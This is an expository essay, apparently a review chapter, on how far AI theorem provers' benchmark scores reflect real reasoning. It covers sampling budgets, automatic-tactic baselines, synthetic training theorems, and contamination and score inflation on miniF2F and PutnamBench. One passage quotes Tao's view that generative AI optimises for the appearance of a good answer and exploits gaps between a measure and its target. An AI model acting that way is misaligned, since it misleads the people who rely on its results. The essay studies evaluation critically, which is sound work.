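When the model wrote out its reasoning, increasing the attempts 256-fold, from 32 to 8,192, raised its score from 75.6% to 82.0%, or about 16 more problems. It solved well over half of the benchmark with a single attempt. Large numbers of attempts have also become less necessary on these problems. *MechMath* (2026), an agent system, solved 242 of the 244 problems and needed an average of about 58 model calls on the harder ones.

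The number of attempts allowed matters much more on difficult problems. On PutnamBench, Leang and colleagues' Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 problems with 32 attempts each, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048, so nearly half of the final total required more than 32 attempts. If a prover typically needs a thousand attempts to solve a problem, it fails 99.9% of the time, and its success depends heavily on using Lean to identify the one script that works.

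According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*, the mathematician uses "artificial general cleverness" for the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised means. These means may be random, rely on raw computing power or draw on training data, and they work especially well when strict checks filter out wrong answers. Tao distinguishes this ability from true intelligence.

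Mathematicians also search, trying approaches that fail, and Newell listed search among the abilities that chess demands of human players. *Calabi-Yau at 50* goes further and says that AI guesswork checked by a compiler is a good description of how mathematics is done. The comparison is fair, but a mathematician rejects most bad ideas before writing them down, while a prover with a large budget leaves much of that filtering to the kernel. A score at one attempt is therefore closer to measuring the prover's own judgement than a score at 8,192 attempts, which measures the prover and the kernel together.

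Another reply is that a large budget achieves little without a good model. On a slightly smaller version of PutnamBench, the older Self-play Theorem Prover solved 8 problems with 3,200 attempts per problem, and Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 7 with 512. Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 with 32. On miniF2F, the two older provers stayed below 68% even with 25,600 attempts. Both had extensive training, so a blind search of the same size would presumably do far worse on proofs with many steps. In an earlier experiment with the budget fixed at 128 attempts, reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), fine-tuning the base model raised the number of miniF2F problems it solved by about two-thirds. What the model has learned clearly matters more than the number of attempts, but none of these comparisons shows whether it learned general methods or became familiar with similar problems.

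The table also shows that 32 attempts with written reasoning did slightly better than 8,192 attempts without it. Each attempt with reasoning was about ten times as long, but the model still produced only about 1/25 as much text per problem. Working through intermediate steps seems to help in a way that repeated attempts cannot easily replace. However, the two modes also had different training, which could explain part of the difference, and the written steps may not match what the model computes internally.

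### What automatic tactics solve alone

Some theorems that look hard need almost no guidance. In *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) tested how much of miniF2F current software can solve without a language model. `grind`, a general-purpose Lean tactic, solved 79 of the 244 test problems, or 32.4%. The fixed list of tactics that Zheng and colleagues tried in 2021 had solved 18.0%.

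The team also translated the benchmark into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in solver that tries to prove statements automatically. Dafny accepted an empty proof for 95 problems (38.9%). Together, the two tools solved 107 problems, or 44%. Dafny could use a library of definitions and standard facts, some of which the team assumed without proof. But Dafny solved 201 problems with empty proofs across both halves of the benchmark, and it still solved 142 of them after the team removed the file of definitions.

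The first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad, in 1959, was to prove that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor greater than 1. A person might notice that 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1, so any common factor must divide 1. Seed-Prover's Lean proof instead applies Euclid's algorithm through a series of explicit rewrites. A reader who saw only that proof might credit the model with impressive reasoning, but Dafny's solver, which was designed for checking software, can settle the question in one step.

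The share of problems that automatic tactics can solve falls quickly as the problems get harder. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) ran automatic tactics on miniF2F in the proof assistant Rocq. The tactics solved 52 of the 244 problems (21%). They solved 35% of the easy group, 6% of the medium group and 3% of the hard group.

These figures show that a correct proof does not always rule out guessing. A blind search has no realistic chance of finding a particular ten-step proof, but if one of 50 commands closes the goal immediately, trying all 50 is enough. About a third of the problems in miniF2F can be solved with a single known command. A score of 75% on this benchmark is therefore much weaker evidence of reasoning than the same score on problems that automation cannot solve. The gain over the automatic baseline is more informative. In Dafny, Bakšys and colleagues found that the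 best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 62.7% with four attempts, 23.8 percentage points above the score for empty proofs.

Training can also shift work from the model to the tactics. *REAP* (2026) describes a small prover that made fewer separate decisions per proof after reinforcement learning, while the tactics did more computation at each step. Its proofs also relied more on useful intermediate results. Fewer decisions do not necessarily mean less reasoning, because choosing a good intermediate result can be the hardest part of a proof. In the Putnam proof about composite numbers, `ring` did the multiplication but the model had to choose the values, so only the multiplication was, in Block's terms, an echo of someone else's work.

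### Where mathematicians disagree

Mathematicians' views of AI have changed quickly. In 2024, Terence Tao compared working with an OpenAI model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". In March 2026, Nicholson (2026) reports in *Terence Tao*, he called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. By that December, Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, assumed that machines can assemble valid proofs at scale. He argues that mathematicians now have to decide for themselves which results matter, because the difficulty of a proof no longer determines this.

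Still, a valid proof does not show how the system produced it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that most public evidence of what these systems can do doesn't come from controlled conditions. Developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the overlap with earlier literature. He also calls generative AI "ungrounded", because it optimises for the appearance of a good answer and is therefore unusually good at exploiting gaps between a measure and what it is meant to measure. Checking proofs with the kernel closes most of that gap for validity, but it can't show whether a proof came from general skill or familiarity. As better evidence, Tao cites First Proof, a test on research problems with unpublished solutions. For seven of the ten problems in its second batch, at least one of four AI systems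 gave an acceptable answer.

Other critics want a proof to provide understanding. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean code, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard's reaction: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof's author released no explanation in ordinary language. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can grasp, share and learn from. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, thinks that knowing a statement is true has value even without insight, and he asks models to prove things in his own research. But he has seen little evidence that they can sustain the work of building a theory.

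These are serious concerns about what mathematics is for, but they don't show that the machine failed to reason, because an argument can be valid and new even if it is unreadable. The Riemann proof meets the outcome standard, and it is also strong evidence of generalisation because there was no accepted proof to copy. We can infer little from its length about how the machine produced it.

### The meaning a score can test

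A benchmark measures reasoning almost directly if reasoning means producing correct proofs, once evaluators have dealt with faulty statements and scoring errors. But if reasoning means the process of finding a proof, the score is too indirect, because a system could earn the same score by looking up proofs, searching blindly with a powerful tactic, or making a careful chain of inferences. To identify the process, researchers would have to study the model's internal computation, or at least test whether its written steps affect the result.

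Defining reasoning as generalisation, unlike defining it by process, lets us predict scores. If a prover has learned general methods, it should keep succeeding when the problems no longer resemble its training examples. If its skill comes only from training on many similar problems, its success rate should fall. Generality is also much of why companies are interested in mathematics. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning, told Quanta Magazine that companies see the combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

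Chollet's advice to control for built-in knowledge, experience and difficulty applies fairly directly to provers. The built-in knowledge includes the tactics and Mathlib, so evaluators can report what the tactics solve alone. They can also fix the computing budget so that a larger search is not mistaken for greater skill. Experience is the hardest of the three to control, because a human-written problem may still closely resemble the synthetic training data.

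## How synthetic training theorems are made and how far they transfer

How closely a test problem resembles the synthetic training data depends mainly on the generator. Some generators work from axioms alone, without any human-chosen theorems. If a prover trained on their output proves human-written theorems, it has clearly transferred some skill to new material. Other generators rewrite competition problems. If a prover trained on those solves more competition problems, it is harder to tell how much of the skill is general.

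### Random deduction from axioms

The simplest kind of generator starts with the axioms of a subject and keeps drawing conclusions from them. Aygün, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Learning To Prove From Synthetic Theorems*, built one for first-order logic, a formal language that is less expressive than Lean's but can handle parts of geometry and algebra. It relies on Robinson's resolution rule. From "X is not human or X is mortal" and "Socrates is human", for example, resolution gives "Socrates is mortal". The generator works like this:

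1. Pick two axioms that resolution can combine and derive a new statement.
2. Combine the new statement with an axiom or an earlier result, choosing at random among the possibilities.
3. Continue for ten steps, using the newest statement each time.
4. Output the last statement as a theorem.

Every theorem made this way is true if the axioms are. The team generated 25,000 training theorems for each of ten sets of axioms, covering subjects such as geometry, group theory and set theory. A basic prover without learning tried to prove them. The team then trained neural networks to predict which statements derived during a search would end up in the finished proof, and the prover used these predictions to choose its next inference.

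The test consisted of 606 human-written theorems from TPTP, a standard library for comparing provers. The basic prover solved 255 of them (42%), and the best trained version solved 326 (54%), although its training included no human-written theorems. Of the 351 theorems that the basic prover missed, a network trained on synthetic theorems helped solve 77, compared with 45 for the same type of network trained on human-written theorems from TPTP. However, the human-written training set could contain only theorems that the basic prover had already solved, so it had at most 255 across all ten subjects. The comparison therefore shows that thousands of synthetic theorems can be more useful for training than a few dozen human-written ones, but not that each synthetic theorem is more useful.

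One of the two types of network used only 38 summary numbers, such as counts of variables, while the other processed the full structure of each statement. The more detailed network made better predictions on new synthetic theorems in nine of the ten subjects, but it solved 30 fewer human-written theorems. This may be partly because it was about ten times slower and every proof had a five-minute limit.

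In *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data*, Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues (2021) improved both the generator and the prover. Random deduction tends to produce enormous statements, so the new generator favoured short ones. The team chose the generator's settings to make the theorems as hard as possible for E, a conventional prover with hand-tuned search rules, while limiting their average size. The neural prover also learned from its own proofs as it improved. It solved 72% of the TPTP theorems, again without training on any human-written theorems.

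That figure covers the same 606 theorems, not the whole library. The team had excluded very large sets of axioms, subjects that need a built-in notion of equality and subjects with fewer than ten theorems. E is still stronger, having solved 529 of the 606 (87%) with its automatic settings in the earlier experiment. But the case for transfer rests on the improvement over a prover with no learning, from 42% to 72%, so E's score doesn't affect it.

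On new theorems from the generator, the larger of the two neural networks scored close to 100% in most subjects. It did worse on human-written theorems, some of which have a form that the generator cannot produce. The generator produces only single statements that follow from the axioms, which excludes theorems that add their own assumptions or claim that something exists. About 78% of the TPTP theorems fit this form, but only 4 of the 30 in number theory do. The trained provers of 2020 also solved no more number theory theorems than the basic one.

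### AlphaGeometry

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues applied random deduction to plane geometry on a much larger scale. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, has a deduction engine that applies fixed rules about angles, lengths and circles until it finds no new facts. This is not enough for many olympiad problems, because the proof needs a point that isn't in the problem statement. For example, the textbook proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles works by adding the midpoint of the third side, which splits the triangle into two congruent halves. AlphaGeometry uses a language model to suggest such points, and the engine runs again after each suggestion.

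To train the language model, the team needed problems whose solutions include extra points. It generated them as follows:

1. Draw a random figure from a list of construction steps, such as taking the centroid of a triangle.
2. Run the deduction engine to find all the facts that follow.
3. For each fact, trace back which parts of the figure its proof used.
4. Turn the fact into a problem that includes only the points needed to state it, and move any other points into the solution.

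In the paper's example, the fact is that line HA is perpendicular to line BC. Its proof uses two points, D and E, that are not needed to draw either line, so the model learns to add them.

The AlphaGeometry team generated nearly a billion random figures and obtained more than 100 million distinct theorems, about 9% of which needed extra points added to the figure. None of the test problems appeared among them. Most of the synthetic problems were also much simpler than the test problems, since only about 0.05% had proofs longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the test. The generator still contained human knowledge, because people chose its construction steps and deduction rules.

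The test, often called IMO-30, has 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2000. AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the average of 25.9 for gold medallists. The engine alone solved 14, and with human-designed rules for adding points it solved 18. The language model, trained only on synthetic theorems, therefore seemed to account for 11 of the 25 solved problems.

Later teams found that much simpler methods could do nearly as well. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) retested Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s. The method assigns coordinates to the points, turns the assumptions and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. AlphaGeometry's developers had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues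 solved 15 with it, even though their software could not express four of the others. A laptop took less than five seconds on each of the 15 except one. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15.

Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, run together without the language model, solved 21 problems. Part of the engine was new in 2024, so the result isn't entirely classical, but neither program was trained on synthetic theorems.

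*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) poses a more direct challenge. It tests two methods that add points to the figure without using a neural network. The first chooses the points at random, which AlphaGeometry's original comparisons had not included, and it solved 25 problems. The full method, HAGeo, prefers points with a special position, such as a midpoint that also lies on a circle in the figure, and it solved 28.

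| Method | Learned from synthetic theorems? | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's deduction engine alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method, 2024 test | No | 15 |
| Deduction engine with human-designed rules for adding points | No | 18 |
| Deduction engine and Wu's method | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| Faster deduction engine with random points | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
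| HAGeo | No | 28 |

Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which would reduce its score to 24. The proof, for a problem from 2020, assumes that three points lie on a line without showing that they do. AlphaGeometry's engine is not a proof kernel like Lean's, so a bug in its rules can cause it to accept a faulty proof.

The comparison with random points is imperfect because the newer engine runs about 20 times faster and can also recognise when two constructions give the same point. But on its own it solves only 15 problems, about as many as AlphaGeometry's engine, so most of the improvement comes from running it repeatedly with different extra points. On a new set of 409 problems, random points solved 204 and AlphaGeometry 177, with roughly the same number of engine runs. The difference was entirely in the easier problems, as each method solved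 15 of those rated 4 or higher on a seven-point scale of difficulty.

AlphaGeometry's language model probably learned something useful. The system still solved 21 problems with less than 2% of its usual search budget, and also 21 when the model was trained on a fifth of the data. But if random choices and a fast engine can match the full score, we can infer little from that score about how much the model learned from the 100 million theorems.

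According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), AlphaGeometry's successor solves 84% of all the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original. The original's score of 25 out of 30 left out problems that its language couldn't express. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, an agent that solved 44 of 50 olympiad geometry problems from those years, two more than AlphaGeometry2. It used 13,000 training examples, about 25,000 times fewer than AlphaGeometry2, but that count leaves out whatever InternGeometry's underlying language model had learned beforehand.

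Specialised geometry systems may no longer be necessary for competitions. Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing ordinary prose proofs, and each earned full credit on five problems (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026).

### Imitating a human library

Random deduction makes few theorems that a person would bother to state. Wang and Deng (2020), in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, tried to make the output more natural by training the generator on human proofs. Their generator, MetaGen, uses Metamath, a proof language with a single inference rule: replace the variables in a known theorem with other expressions. To make a new theorem, MetaGen takes these steps:

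1. Pick a theorem from the library, favouring those that human proofs use often.
2. For each of its assumptions, find an existing proof, or part of one, that ends in a matching statement.
3. Fill in any variables that are still open.
4. Join the pieces into a new theorem with a complete proof, and add it to the pool for later use.

One library theorem states that if A = B, then applying an operation to A and C gives the same result as applying it to B and C. Setting A to 2, B to 1 + 1 and C to 2, with addition as the operation, gives 2 + 2 = (1 + 1) + 2, provided that 2 = 1 + 1. If the pool contains a proof of 2 = 1 + 1, MetaGen can attach it and drop the condition. Neural networks make the choices in steps 2 and 3. For comparison, the pair tested a version that makes those choices at random.

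The test used 2,720 theorems from set.mm, the largest Metamath library. The table shows how many of them the same prover proved after training on different amounts of human and synthetic material.

| Human proofs in training | No synthetic theorems | With random generator | With learned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 219 | 346 | 357 |
| 2,179 | 454 | 457 | 472 |
| 21,786 | 557 | 565 | 600 |

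The first row overstates the benefit of synthetic data because an untrained prover is a weak comparison. A simple alternative based on text similarity and a language model, which also needs no proofs, solved 312. The number of synthetic theorems also varies, from 300,000 in the first row to ten million in the last. In the middle row, a million synthetic theorems helped about as much as doubling the number of human proofs, which brought the total to 476.

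The last row is the most informative because it shows what synthetic theorems add when human proofs are already plentiful. Adding ten million synthetic theorems raised the number of test theorems proved from 557 to 600 (20.5% to 22.1%). Training on theorems from the random generator accounted for only 8 of the 43 extra successes, so most of the benefit came from making the theorems more like human ones.

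That resemblance is useful for proving more theorems in the same library, but it is weaker evidence of general skill because the test theorems were a random sample from set.mm. Human proofs in the training set could also cite test theorems as known facts, so the test theorems' statements, though not their proofs, were available during training.

When reviewers asked whether synthetic data caused overfitting, the two authors answered that it did not, because MetaGen samples its theorems at random and every new theorem has a proof that follows a path not found in the existing data. This is a reasonable reply to the worry that the prover was memorising particular proofs, but it doesn't rule out that the prover had become specialised in the patterns of one library. The authors also reported a gain on a second Metamath library, from 378 to 398 of 903 test theorems, but for that experiment they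 trained the generator on human proofs from the second library.

### Translating and rewriting competition problems

Most of the recent Lean provers train on problems that people wrote in ordinary language and a model translated into Lean. This method can draw on a large supply of interesting mathematics. *OProver* (2026), a paper about a newer prover, describes constructing synthetic data as now central to progress in the field.

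*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to extend such a collection. The first uses failed proofs. When the prover gets stuck, Lean's `extract_goal` command turns what remains to be proved into a separate statement, usually easier than the original. The failed attempt may have led to a false goal, so the team also adds the statement's negation, and the prover learns to handle both.

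In the other method, a general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B, first tries to solve a problem in ordinary language. It then writes easier versions if the prover failed on the problem, or harder ones if the prover solved it. Another model translates the new problems into Lean, and a filter removes any that seem trivial or wrong. If a statement seems false, its negation goes into the training set.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also learned from parts of harder problems. Ren and colleagues had a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, split difficult theorems into smaller goals. They used the proofs of these goals to build the prover's first training examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Leang and colleagues altered the formal statements directly and didn't require Lean to verify a proof for every variant.

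The resulting provers do well on human-written problems. The 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 88.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 20 times larger, solved 82.4%. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts each when it could use Lean's error messages to repair its proofs, compared with 47 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 1,024 attempts each.

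It is hard to say how much the synthetic problems contributed to this lead, because Goedel-Prover-V2 also has a different base model, learns to correct its own errors, and averages the weights of several stages of training. In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues varied the error messages, the amount of reinforcement learning and the averaging, but they did not train a version without the synthetic problems. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test by comparing provers trained on four sets of translated problems. The best results came from a set that merged the output of two translation models, but that set was also the largest, so the benefit may have come from quantity as much as from variety.

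### Where the seed problems come from

The training data for the first Goedel-Prover includes 1.64 million formal statements translated from Numina, a large collection of school and competition problems. Numina includes problems from AMC, AIME, various olympiads and MATH, which are also the sources of most of miniF2F. Another common starting point, Lean Workbook, consists largely of problems that users posted on Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition mathematics.

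These collections contain problems of the same types as miniF2F, and they may contain some of the same problems unless developers removed them. PutnamBench is less similar, because it tests university mathematics and Numina is mostly school-level. But people discuss Putnam problems on the same forum, so some overlap is possible there too.

The translations are often wrong. People who checked a sample of the unsolved statements in Goedel-Pset-v1, the set released with the first Goedel-Prover, found that over 80% were mistranslated. In response, Lin and colleagues trained a translator that produced acceptable translations of 228 out of 300 competition problems, compared with 161 for the earlier Kimina-Autoformalizer. Bad translations waste computing time and may also make a training set less similar to the benchmark than its sources suggest.

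Developers also reuse one another's data. The prover in *Compile to Compress* (2026) was trained on problems from Goedel-Pset-v1. Goedel-Prover-V2 was first trained on proofs generated by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and it in turn generated training proofs for Pythagoras-Prover. If a benchmark problem gets into one of these collections, it can affect provers whose developers never added it. Agreement between several provers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were partly trained on the same examples.

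### Self-play

A generator can also adjust as the prover improves. In self-play, one model proposes conjectures and another tries to prove them. Minimo, an early example described in *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024), learned from scratch. It aimed to propose conjectures that its current prover could prove, but only with difficulty.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, used the idea with language models that already knew some mathematics. The usual alternative is expert iteration, in which a prover attempts a fixed set of problems, trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, and then tries again. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) spent more than 20,000 CPU days on this process with Lean Workbook. Progress slows once the remaining problems are too hard, because failed attempts provide no proofs to learn from. STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) fills the gap with problems of its own:

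1. A conjecturer writes new statements, often variants of known results.
2. The prover makes several attempts at each one, and Lean checks them.
3. The prover trains on the successful proofs.
4. The conjecturer trains on the statements that the prover could only just prove, so its next ones tend to be harder.

A conjecture that the prover proves on every attempt is too easy to be useful, and one that it never proves may be false. A conjecture that it proves on, say, one attempt in ten is more instructive. The prover and the model that proposes conjectures have compatible goals, unlike opponents in chess. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that most mathematical theory of self-play concerns adversaries, and examines when cooperative self-play can widen the range of theorems a prover can prove.

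STP proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook, more than twice the previous best from expert iteration (13.1%). This is good evidence that invented problems can help a prover with difficult human-written ones. But STP had practised on Lean Workbook during training, so the result doesn't show how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

The advantage was much smaller on separate benchmarks. Dong and Ma reported 65.0% on miniF2F with 3,200 attempts per problem. Goedel-Prover-SFT, which used expert iteration on translated problems and had no conjecturer, reached 62.7% with the same number of attempts. The difference is about six problems, and the two provers are also nearly level on PutnamBench. They differ in other ways besides self-play, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. It does suggest that a prover can double its success rate on the practice collection while gaining only modestly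 elsewhere.

One possible reason is that the conjectures become too similar. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting statements are varied. Rewarding a conjecturer for barely provable statements does not obviously encourage it to cover mathematics evenly, because it can keep getting the reward in an area where it has learned to produce them.

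Newer versions try to guide the conjecturer more closely. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 generated 6.3 million outputs during self-play and overtook the score that the 671-billion-parameter version reached with four attempts. The paper's stated aim is to solve any given problem with enough computing power, using the conjectures as stepping stones. Training on variants of a test problem during the test takes the same idea further. Success of this kind shows that a prover can use synthetic problems to reach a chosen target, but not that it gains a general skill that transfers to problems nobody had specified.

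### When transfer is well supported

The most convincing evidence of transfer would come from an experiment that trained the same prover with and without synthetic theorems, then tested both versions on theorems from a source the generator had never used. A method without learning, given similar computing power, would also have to do clearly worse.

The early work on first-order logic comes closest to testing whether training on synthetic theorems helps a prover with human-written ones. Its generator had only the axioms, and the basic prover, which does no learning, serves as a direct comparison. The comparison shows that such training can help. But each prover was trained and tested on theorems about the same set of axioms, so the skill may not extend to other subjects.

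AlphaGeometry's generator was just as independent of its test, but the results with random points make it unclear how much the training contributed. MetaGen has the best comparison of training with and without synthetic data, although its training and test theorems came from the same library. Adding synthetic data to a full set of human proofs produced only a small gain, so ten million extra theorems don't necessarily make a large difference.

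The evidence is weakest for the provers with the highest scores. Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solve many human-written problems that automatic tactics can't, so they have learned a great deal from their training as a whole. We don't know how much of that came from the synthetic problems, or how much would remain on mathematics unlike the competitions that supplied the seeds. miniF2F scores can't settle either question, because miniF2F draws on the same competitions.

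## What it means for a score to be inflated

A prover that trained on competition problems and then solves 90% of a different set of competition problems may fully deserve its 90%. It depends on what the reader wants to conclude from the number. The inflation of a score is the amount by which it exceeds the score that the same system would get on a target population, meaning the set of problems that the conclusion is about:

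inflation = benchmark score − expected score on the target population.

The expected score is the average success rate on problems drawn at random from the target population, with the same number of attempts and computing budget as on the benchmark.

The same score can therefore be fair for one claim and badly inflated for another. Suppose a prover solves 90% of miniF2F and would solve 88% of next year's problems from the same contests. The score is inflated by 2 points as a claim about those contests, but could be inflated by far more as a claim about software. In *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested provers on 600 statements that must be proved to show that a program works as intended. Half of them come from C code in real use, including parts of the Linux kernel. The best specialised prover proved 2.08% of the statements with one attempt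 at each, and OpenAI's o4-mini proved 1.19%.

Newer models would presumably do better. Even this comparison needs a stated target population. Xu and colleagues removed hints that human developers had written for conventional provers, and they chose the statements so that the strongest conventional tool would prove only 20% to 25% of them. If the target population is the statements engineers meet in practice, with hints, these 600 are harder than average.

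Contamination means that the training data contains test problems, their solutions or close copies. It often inflates scores, but a score can be inflated without contamination or fair despite it.

### An invented example

Suppose a benchmark has 200 problems, and the training data contain close variants of 80 of them. A prover solves 78 of these 80 problems and 102 of the other 120. Its overall score is 90%, but it scores 85% on the problems without variants. If the target population consists of problems with no variant in the training data, the overall score may be inflated by 5 percentage points.

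That is correct only if the two groups are equally hard. They may well not be, because textbooks, forums and generators produce many versions of standard exercises and few versions of strange ones. To measure the inflation, we would need to know how many of the 80 problems the prover would have solved if its training data had left out the variants. Call that share r. If the variants made no difference to the other 120 problems, then

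inflation = 0.4 × (97.5% − r),

where 0.4 is the share of the benchmark that has variants and 97.5% is the prover's score on that part. If the 80 problems were easy and the prover would have solved 76 of them anyway, r is 95% and the inflation is 1 point. If they were hard and it would have solved only 48, r is 60% and the inflation is 15 points. The figure of 5 points comes from assuming that r is 85%, the same as for the other group. The benchmark results alone are compatible with all three.

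### Four routes to a higher score

The most obvious cause of an inflated score is training data that contains the statement of a test problem, perhaps with its solution. For a prover, the copy can be in Lean or in ordinary language, because developers usually train the underlying language model on much of the web before training it to write proofs.

A problem can also reappear in different words. "Prove that ab ≤ 1 if a² + b² = 2" is the same exercise as "the squares of two real numbers add up to 2; show that their product is at most 1". Autoformalisation multiplies such copies because a model can translate one source problem many times. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe turning about 1 million problems into around 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof.

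Two different theorems can share a proof template. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope et al., 2023) gives an example from Mathlib about quaternions, an extension of the complex numbers. The conjugate of a product ab is the conjugate of b times the conjugate of a. Two further lemmas apply this rule when a or b is already a conjugate. Their proofs are identical. Each applies the product rule and then cancels the double conjugate. A prover that has seen one proof can prove the other lemma by repeating it.

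The last route to inflation is choosing a prover by its test score, which can raise the published score even when the training and test problems don't overlap. Suppose a developer saves ten versions of a prover, each of which would solve 80% of the target population, and tests them all on the same number of problems as miniF2F's test half. With 244 problems, chance typically moves a score by about 2.6 points. If the ten errors were independent, the best score, which the developer would publish, would average about 84%. Versions from one training run tend to solve the same problems, so the real effect is probably smaller. Choosing a generator or a mixture of training data by its benchmark score inflates the score in the same way. Developers can avoid the problem by using miniF2F's separate development half for these choices.

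### What developers' filters catch and miss

Most developers try to prevent copying by deleting training examples that match a benchmark. Leang and colleagues compared the training data for Pythagoras-Prover with miniF2F and PutnamBench in five ways, and discarded an example if any of these checks found a match:

1. Standardise capitals, punctuation, numerals and Lean variable names, then look for identical statements.
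2. Look for a shared run of ten words in ordinary language or five tokens in Lean.
3. Convert each statement into a list of numbers that represents its content (an embedding), and look for lists that are very similar.
4. Compare the logical structure of the Lean statements, to catch the same theorem in a different notation.
5. Strip the names and constants from the proofs and compare the remaining sequences of tactics.

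Searching for identical statements misses any real rewording. Searching for shared runs of words catches light editing, but a thorough paraphrase has no ten-word run in common with the original. In Lean, the risk is removing too much. `(x : ℝ)` alone is five tokens by some counts, so applying the rule literally would throw out much of any collection. The team presumably made exceptions for common phrases.

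Embeddings can catch paraphrases, but they also respond to topic and style, so a strict threshold deletes unrelated problems and a loose one misses disguised copies. Comparing logical structure avoids depending on wording but can miss matches between statements that differ only by simple algebra. For example, a ≤ b + 1 and a − 1 ≤ b have different structures, although `linarith` derives either from the other.

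Comparing tactics is the only check aimed at shared proof templates, and it requires a proof of the benchmark problem. Few PutnamBench proofs are available in a usable form, partly on purpose. Eric Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, explained in an online discussion that the team had released its Putnam proofs as a PDF instead of plain text because Tsoukalas had worried about them leaking into training data. This precaution also makes it harder to check for shared templates.

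A larger gap is that the five checks cover only the data the team put together. Pythagoras-Prover started from Qwen3, a general language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the checks could not remove anything Qwen3 had already learned.

*daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how many benchmark matches its filter found in a collection of 33.7 billion tokens, drawn from sources that included Lean Workbook and the Art of Problem Solving forum. The filter removed comments and proofs from each Lean file, standardised the characters and the theorem's name, and looked for exact matches with the benchmarks. It did much the same for problems in ordinary language.

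| Benchmark | Problems found in the training data | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 16 | 244 | 6.6% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 9 | 360 | 2.5% |
| ProofNet | 2 | 186 | 1.1% |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 0.3% |
| PutnamBench | 1 | 672 | 0.1% |
| FATE (abstract and commutative algebra) | 0 | 350 | 0% |

The team deleted these examples, which made up at most 0.034% of the collection, before training. Even that small a share of the training data can include a noticeable share of a benchmark. If another developer used the same sources without a filter, and its prover solved all 16 miniF2F problems only because of the copies, the prover's score would rise by 6.6 points. The actual effect would probably be much smaller, since a strong prover can solve most miniF2F problems without the copies.

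The counts are also minimums. Renaming a variable seems to be enough to avoid an exact match, and a Lean statement with fewer than 20 tokens isn't counted automatically. Zhu and colleagues set approximate matches aside for human review and left them out of the table. These could matter more than the exact matches, because public collections often contain several versions of the same contest problem.

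Comparing the training data with the test problems cannot detect selection, which means choosing a model by its test score. Zhu and colleagues scored their models on miniF2F's test problems after each of five passes through the fine-tuning data, and they also used those problems to compare ingredients of the training data. Such experiments are informative, but a developer who then picked the best-scoring version as the final model would raise its score without adding any overlap between the training data and the test problems.

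### LeanDojo's two ways of splitting Mathlib

In 2023, Yang and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the effect of near-copies. They extracted 98,734 theorems and proofs from Mathlib and set aside 2,000 for testing in two ways. One was to choose at random, which often left a test theorem's close relatives in the training data, as with the two quaternion lemmas. The other was to choose only theorems whose proofs use at least one premise (a library theorem or definition) that no training proof uses. This rule keeps the two quaternion lemmas on the same side of the split, because both rely on the product rule.

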